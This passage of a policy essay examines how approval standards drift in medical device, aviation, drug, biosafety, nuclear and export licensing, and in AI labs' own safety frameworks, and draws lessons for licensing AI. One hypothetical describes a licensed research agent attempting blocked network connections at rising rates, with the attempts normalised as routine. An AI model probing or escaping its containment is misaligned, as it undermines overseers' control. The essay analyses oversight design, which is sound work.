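Recall data give a less clear picture of the whole system. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered potentially serious or fatal. Of the recalled devices, 71% had come through 510(k) and 19% through full premarket approval. Fully reviewed devices were heavily over-represented, since only about 1% of devices enter the market through full approval, compared with about a third through 510(k). This is unsurprising because the law reserves full approval for the riskiest products, so the raw shares cannot show which route works better.

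A comparison within the 510(k) route is more informative. Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that devices with the most serious kind of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices without one to descend from a product with such a recall. Even with matching, some of the difference may arise because certain kinds of device are hard to make safely.

Small differences can add up even if every reviewer applies the test correctly. Suppose a licensing body approves a new AI model as long as it is no more than 5% riskier than the last, perhaps because its tests cannot detect a smaller change. If each version uses the full allowance, the twentieth successor is 1.05^20, or about 2.65, times as risky as the original. A developer that updates its model weekly would reach that level in about five months, and after a year the risk would be nearly 13 times the original.

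This calculation assumes that every version is riskier than the last. If half the versions were 5% riskier and half 5% safer, the twentieth would be slightly safer than the first. But AI developers mostly try to make each model more capable than the last, so the changes tend to go in one direction. For the hip, 95 would be the wrong number to use in the formula, because its 95 ancestors were spread across the branches of a family tree and did not form a single line.

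A licensing body could avoid the drift by comparing each update with the last version that passed a full review, so that the 5% allowance applies to the total change. Tests too crude to detect a 5% increase might still detect a cumulative increase of 165%.

The FDA did tighten the rules for hip replacements in 2016, when it ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hips to seek full approval, and none of these devices remained on the American market. But it did not adopt the Institute of Medicine's broader proposal to replace substantial equivalence with a test of safety and effectiveness. *IOM: FDA Should Abandon 510(k) But Agency, Industry Disagree* (FDAnews, 2011) reports that the FDA and the industry disagreed with the proposal. Most medical devices that use AI now enter the market through the 510(k) route, so the chest-scan model probably would too.

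The Institute's committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it thought that doctors' continued use of the old devices gave some confidence in them. That continued use is real evidence by the test of dates, and it may justify clearing a close copy of an old device. But it gives little reason to trust a hip implant with a new shape or a language model with new tools.

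### Letting the applicant do the checking

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees had done most of the checking.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff, who know the product better than officials do. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, although an aircraft still had to meet the same regulations.

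The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA remained on Boeing's payroll. In a company survey that November, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found several cases in which these employees knew of a safety problem and didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

By 2015 the FAA had reason to doubt Boeing's reliability. It was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against the company, most of them over failures to fix known problems or report them on time. Boeing settled them for an initial $12 million under an agreement that took effect in January 2016. Over the same years, the FAA delegated a growing share of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing. During development, Boeing raised the amount MCAS could move the tail stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the FAA continued to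 leave the assessment of MCAS to Boeing.

Delegation had a good record before the crashes. The FAA had used it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee's staff argued that this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Democratic staff wrote that account, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A separate panel set up by the transportation secretary reported that every expert it asked thought certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect".

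The engineer's reason was that the MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so it did not have to meet some later safety rules. One of those rules covered how the cockpit alerts the crew to faults. Boeing argued that compliance would be impractical and cost more than the safety gain justified, and the FAA granted an exception. Pilot confusion contributed to both crashes, and some experts think a modern alerting system might have helped.

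Congress passed a reform in December 2020 with support from both parties. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, restricted the FAA's delegation of reviews of novel and critical features, and made it illegal to interfere with manufacturers' employees who do the FAA's work. It also ended the exception on crew alerts for aircraft certified after December 2022. That month, two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified, and Congress exempted them from the deadline in return for other safety improvements. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against employees who do the FAA's work.

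The FAA has been more careful about letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It stopped the company from doing so in 2019 and returned some of the work in September 2025, only after reviewing Boeing's production quality. At first Boeing could issue certificates only in alternate weeks, which let FAA inspectors compare Boeing's weeks with their own.

An AI licensing body would face strong pressure to delegate testing to the developer, since the developer's engineers understand the model and the body may have too few officials to run every test. It might run 60 of 90 tests itself for the first research agent but only ten for the fifth. A law could reserve some tests for the state, such as containment tests, and return any delegated test to officials when the developer changes the feature it covers. It could also require the developer's testers to report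 any dangers they find, even if nobody asks.

### Reviewing against the clock

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked over a new drug. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is now ten months for most drugs and six for those that offer a major advance, but the approval test did not change.

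The timing of approvals changed a great deal. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For urgent drugs under the new system, the approval rate among those still awaiting a decision was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

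It is disputed whether hurried approvals are also worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the analysis of "an FDA for AI", published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found serious safety problems in 14% of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

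Carpenter corrected the data that July. He admitted omitting four or five of the FDA's strongest safety warnings, but said the agency's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few was enough to cut the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

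In their 2012 analysis of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues still found that drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the strongest kind and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they addressed both problems, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA, which employed Nardinelli as an economist, had an interest in defending its record.

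One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they reach the deadline more often, and would cause more trouble whenever officials approved them. Approvals before holidays can partly test this, because a drug's difficulty has little to do with the calendar. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays, even without a formal deadline. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. This makes rushing a more plausible cause, though it doesn't settle the argument over the FDA's formal deadlines.

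Applying a lower standard in the last weeks before a deadline would be erosion, because the approaching deadline adds no new information about a drug's safety. Faster review on average is not necessarily erosion, since the fees paid for more reviewers, and staff numbers at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

The FDA began to relax its deadlines in 2008. Under the fee agreement Congress approved in 2012, the review clock for most new drugs starts two months later than before, and later renewals kept that change. Reviewers got more time, but approvals can still cluster just before the deadline. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some approvals from busy periods for a second review.

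AI proposals already set deadlines for reviews, such as the 90-day limit in Romney's Senate bill. Suppose ten applications arrive together and the staff can properly examine only eight in time. If a missed deadline means approval, as it can under one version of MIRI's treaty, either two models are approved unexamined or all ten get a less thorough review. A ban could instead treat an unfinished review as a temporary refusal. Officials would still feel pressure to clear the backlog, so they could publish how many licences they grant in the final week before the deadline and review a random sample of those again before developers may use them.

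### Getting used to warning signs

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the ring had enough material to spare, and classified the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

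The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers and engineers mostly followed their own rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on poor communication and on managers who overrode their engineers.

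On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature for which they had flight data. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The next morning's launch was about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any before it. A booster joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

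The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no obvious link between damage and temperature. The link became much clearer when the commission added the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above.

NASA had new evidence at each step, so this case is harder to judge by the order of events than Boeing's. But the evidence was that a seal had not worked as designed and that the shuttle had survived anyway. Survival showed little about safety, because by the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss suggest only that the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight is probably below about 12%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that NASA's managers had put that chance at one in 100,000. He also objected to the claim that a ring eroded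 a third of the way through had a safety factor of three, since the ring was not supposed to erode at all.

NASA stopped launches for 32 months and redesigned the joint with a third O-ring and heaters. The new joint worked for the rest of the programme, another 110 launches. But NASA went back to accepting anomalies. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the missions for which investigators later had pictures, and NASA came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and seven more astronauts died when the shuttle returned.

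The same thing could happen with a licensed research agent. Suppose that during its first review, the agent tries to open a blocked network connection in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Officials investigate, find that the firewall stopped every attempt, and grant the licence. The next version tries in 3 of every 1,000 runs, and the developer points out that the behaviour is known and has never caused harm. By the fifth version the rate is 20 in 1,000, and the monthly report lists the attempts under routine events.

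Officials could prevent this by specifying in the first licence the rate of blocked attempts at which it lapses. Raising that limit would require evidence about why the agent makes the attempts, and nobody who accepted earlier attempts should take part in the decision. A blocked attempt should also count as a failure of the agent, even though the firewall worked.

### Sending fewer cases to review

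In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review by the Department of Health and Human Services. A panel of officials from across the government would weigh a project's benefits against its risks and consider questions such as whether a safer method could produce the same answer.

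The review was demanding, but few projects reached it. It covered only work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. Staff at the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided which projects to refer to the panel, which had reviewed three by early 2023. That January the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

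A low number could just mean that few scientists do such work, but one disputed project suggests that where the boundary was drawn also mattered. The NIH funded experiments on modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. NIH staff decided that the special review did not apply, because these viruses had not been shown to infect people. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. The NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The viruses were too genetically distant from the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

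The narrow scope was at least partly the result of learning. A federal advisory board had spent about two years on the question, with a long commissioned study of risks and benefits, and concluded in 2016 that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. But in 2023 the same board called the definition too narrow and recommended extending it to less virulent and less transmissible pathogens.

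In May 2024 the government adopted a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 one. They missed the deadline. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of projects. Researchers who were once very unlikely to face the special review now risked losing their funding under a definition that officials had not yet turned into a working policy.

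The AI equivalent would be a law that requires a licence for systems "reasonably anticipated" to automate AI research. A developer might describe its agent as a programming assistant, and if a junior official agreed, the agent would not be reviewed. If 100 dangerous systems were built and only three reached the reviewers, even perfect reviewers would stop just three, while reviewers who saw all 100 and caught only half would stop 50. A licensing body that judged itself by the quality of its reviews would not notice the 97 systems it never reviewed.

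It could find some of them by recording every system that officials excused from review, along with the reason, and fully examining 20 of those systems a year, chosen at random. If three of the 20 needed a licence, roughly 15% of all the excused systems probably did too, though with so small a sample the true share could easily be 5% or 35%.

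## How safety commitments and licence terms have changed in AI

The United States has no agency that licenses AI models, so it has no record of an AI approval test weakening under a licensing law. The closest evidence comes from the safety policies that frontier developers write for themselves and the export licences that the US government requires for advanced AI chips. Developers have revised their policies, and officials have revised the licence requirements, several times since 2023.

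### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that set stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a clause that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

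The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise but changed the evidence Anthropic required of itself, which made the policy less like a rule and more like a standard, in Kaplow's terms. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced tests named in advance with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous ability. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold margin for further scaling, because its testers could not predict such margins with confidence.

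Anthropic made these changes after a year of experience that had taught it about testing rather than about how dangerous the models were. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It dealt with three of these at least partly by rewriting the requirement. A longer interval between tests may well make them better, as the company argues, but it also gives a model more time to improve before the next one.

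Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. It stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. Anthropic cited no new finding for this argument about risk, and it is unclear whether it could have met the broader requirement by the release date.

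In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast about its competitors. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

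Anthropic still has two narrower commitments to delay. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation the company says it fears.

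Both commitments depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, if AI tools doubled the pace of progress but a shortage of chips halved it again, the model would not meet the second test. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at its old rate.

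The definition also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is plausible. It is unknown whether the company also changed the wording because its models were getting close to the threshold.

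Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model's public release and limited its use by employees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company also pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the filters meant to stop misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He also said that no incident had triggered the decision.

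The pause suggests that a company can act on evidence about its safeguards without a binding promise. But Anthropic itself chose how long to pause and can resume when it likes. A licensing body would have had to specify which activities must stop, and the two news reports differ on that point.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). According to Fortune (2025), the company originally said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can sell a model whose abilities reach a "High" threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical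 standard.

The change may be smaller than it sounds. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so both versions might permit the same model. But the company had described "medium" risk for each kind of danger, whereas somebody has to judge what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for being better structured and for taking misaligned models inside the company more seriously, but objects that it sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

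OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite. One was that its models would soon be able to cause severe harm, so it could no longer rely on their weakness to keep them safe. This is evidence about risk, but it supports a stricter test. Another was that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, a need that resulted from its own release schedule.

The framework's first Critical case came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This partial pause did not clearly breach the framework, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold. It reached that conclusion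 on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. But the September announcement still linked to the company's April 2025 post about the framework, so OpenAI seems to have judged its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update first.

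This rewrite did follow new evidence of danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face hack and the early results on Astra as signs of growing risk. The company also expanded its monitoring of models, which Constantin reports adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### If a rival releases first

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

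Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. If OpenAI's scored 8 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards that scored 3, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Other companies with the same clause could do the same, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

The clause makes most sense for misuse, because strict filters on one model may achieve little if anyone can already download an equally capable model that helps with cyberattacks. It makes less sense for loss of control, because each poorly contained system adds a new danger. Under a ban, the authorities should stop an illegal release rather than relax the test for everyone else, because relaxing it would reward the violation.

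Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a similar condition in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, published in May 2024, the laboratory said it would pause further work or add other precautions if a model neared a dangerous ability before safeguards were ready (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the February 2025 version, it added measures against models that deceive their overseers and warned that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

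Google has tightened other parts of its Frontier Safety Framework. In September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version that covered more kinds of risk, and described the approach as "evidence-based". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April 2026 update with stronger security against insiders and well-resourced thieves, but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

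### Were the early promises a mistake?

Anthropic's defenders say the early policies were guesses. In 2023 the company had to describe dangers, tests and safeguards for models that did not exist yet, and it later found that specific lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had been pushing for the change for about a year, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

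Critics reply that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but had not said it depended on other companies. The commenter calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

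The defence is more convincing for the tests than for the pause. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 which evaluations would be useful in 2026, but it did know that it had competitors. A law could separate the two by letting the licensing body update its tests whenever it publishes new evidence, while keeping the duty to stop in the statute.

These policies are weak evidence of how a licensing body would behave, because each company wrote its own test, judged its own models, and could amend the text with its own leadership's approval. A licensing law would bind competitors too, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. Anthropic now recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Johnson reports that Amodei wants Congress to consider letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. But in *We Must Pace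 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

### Export licences for AI chips

US export controls, unlike company policies, are legally binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides whether companies may sell advanced chips to China. It can review licence applications case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them. It has changed its treatment of particular chips several times.

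| Date | Chips | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nvidia A100 and H100 | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800, weaker versions made for China | Brought under the same controls |
| April 2025 | Nvidia H20, a still weaker version | Licence newly required |
| July and August 2025 | Nvidia H20 | Officials agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
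| January 2026 | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X and similar or weaker chips | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets set conditions |

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the 2026 change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*, the chips must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for theirs. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 50% cap on volume, a 25% tariff and strict checks on customers. The presumption of denial remains for re-exports and for transfers within China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

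Officials seem to have chosen which chips to allow and then set the numerical limit to fit them. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limit as a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion, which gives about 20,900, just under the limit.

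The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) traced the new policy to President Trump's announcement five weeks earlier that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The policy did not follow a finding that these chips had become less useful for training powerful AI. The agency said the sales would strengthen national security. One argument for this is that China would otherwise develop its own chips faster, and that refusing a licence achieves less if Chinese chips are already nearly as good. This argument resembles the companies' argument about rivals, and it depends on how good Chinese chips are. Politics is the better-documented cause of the change, because the agency linked the policy to the announcement, and that link does not show how much the evidence about Chinese chips counted.

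A looser policy does not necessarily mean that many more chips reach China. When BIS announced the change, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that White House adviser David Sacks had said China was rejecting the H200. The dispute continued through 2026, and in early December Mowshowitz listed three chip-control bills that Amodei wanted Congress to pass.

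The default changed easily, without needing a vote in Congress. The same agency kept its power to refuse, and exporters still had to apply, but their applications no longer started from a presumption of refusal. If lawmakers writing a superintelligence ban want doubt to count against a developer, they should put a presumption of refusal in the statute.

### Postponed duties in the EU AI Act

The EU needed new legislation to relax its AI Act. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, but also to cut the cost of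 regulation for European business.

The missing standards were a real obstacle, but they were not evidence that high-risk AI had become safer. The publicly stated reasons do not show how much of the delay was due to the standards rather than concern about competitiveness. The same regulation also made the law stricter by banning non-consensual sexual images. Lawmakers added this ban after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced many such images, so in that case they were responding to evidence of harm.

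Postponing a duty can leave some products exempt even after the duty takes effect. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Moving the start date back by 16 months therefore extends this exemption to most high-risk systems released in those months. If lawmakers postponed the start of licensing under a superintelligence ban and kept the same exemption for existing systems, developers would have a strong reason to release their most capable systems before the new date.

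## How licensing can become too slow or too strict

A licensing body can also gradually become stricter or slower without new evidence of danger, refusing more safe systems or taking longer to review each one. Officials have a personal reason to let this happen. If they approve a system that hurts people, the victims can be identified and the legislature may hold hearings, whereas the people who would have benefited from a safe system they refused usually never find out. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) uses the term "invisible graveyard" for patients who die waiting for a good drug.

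### Blame for approvals but not for refusals

In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that his staff could not count them. Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that they could not find a single hearing about a failure to approve a drug. FDA staff also told Seidman about an official, deeply suspicious of drug companies, who could single-handedly block heart drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

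Drug applications also grew longer. The drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Much of the increase was justified. In 1938 the law required evidence only of safety, and thalidomide, a sedative that deformed thousands of babies abroad, later showed how weak the evidence behind a drug could be.

Suppose an AI licensing body adds one test a year, each after some incident, and never drops one. If each test wrongly fails 3% of safe systems, independently of the others, the body refuses 3% of safe systems in the first year and about 46% in the twentieth. Each new test may look reasonable when officials add it. They could measure the total effect by submitting a few systems known to be harmless, without telling the reviewers, and counting the refusals. Congress's auditors could also examine samples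 of both refusals and approvals, so that officials would have to answer for both.

### American nuclear power

US utilities waited an average of 13 months for a licence to build a reactor in 1966, and 37 months in 1970. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caseload had grown sixfold while the regulator's staff grew by half, so caution was not the only cause. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its requirements and issued no operating licences until February 1980. The first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which got its permit in 1974, took thirteen.

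No new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016, as Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026). The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and more than $16 billion over the estimate, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

Analysts disagree about why reactors became so expensive. Pielke considers rule changes during construction the best-documented cause. The median cost of plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. He also blames the variety of American designs, noting that costs fell in South Korea, which built one design repeatedly. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* replies that standardisation has worked mainly where the state runs the industry,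 and puts more of the blame on regulation.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that repeating a design had not lowered construction costs in the United States. For three of the four main standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. A separate analysis of the containment building attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase up to 2017 to safety staff interfering directly with construction. Safety rules probably contributed to some of the rest, but so did low morale and missing tools.

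Weak demand also mattered. Orders had slowed before the accident, and in the 2000s Congress enlarged the NRC's budget by two-thirds for an expected wave of applications that never came. This history doesn't prove that licensing stopped nuclear power, but it suggests that changing the requirements halfway through a project is especially costly. An AI licence could therefore fix the tests for a training run at approval and let officials add others midway only if they identify a serious danger.

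In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) also lists deadlines for the NRC's decisions: 18 months for a new reactor and 12 for the continued operation of an old one. In March 2026 the NRC said it would finish the rules by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by September it had scheduled the main reactor licensing rule for 26 February 2027, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows.

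The NRC did finish several other reforms in 2026. In March it adopted a framework for any type of reactor, so developers of unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect the framework to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. In October the agency let applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

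According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced in November that it would focus its independent safety committee on novel designs and significant safety issues, partly to meet the deadlines. Longstreth and colleagues had recommended a similar change but warned that too much restructuring could slow the agency down and damage public confidence. The committee's early record gives some reason for care. In 1956 it found too little information to conclude that a new type of reactor near Detroit could run safely. The government permitted construction anyway, and two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, although no radiation escaped.

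### The drug lag

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. The law was supposed to remove useless drugs, so he checked whether those were the ones that had disappeared. If they were, drugs introduced after 1962 should have kept their sales better than earlier ones as doctors gained experience with them, but Mulligan (2021) recounts in *Peltzman Revisited* that they did not. Peltzman concluded that the law had cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

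The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman had allowed for earlier trends, and objected that the agency's idea of "important" was subjective. At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed him to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, so one of his two examples supported the FDA's caution.

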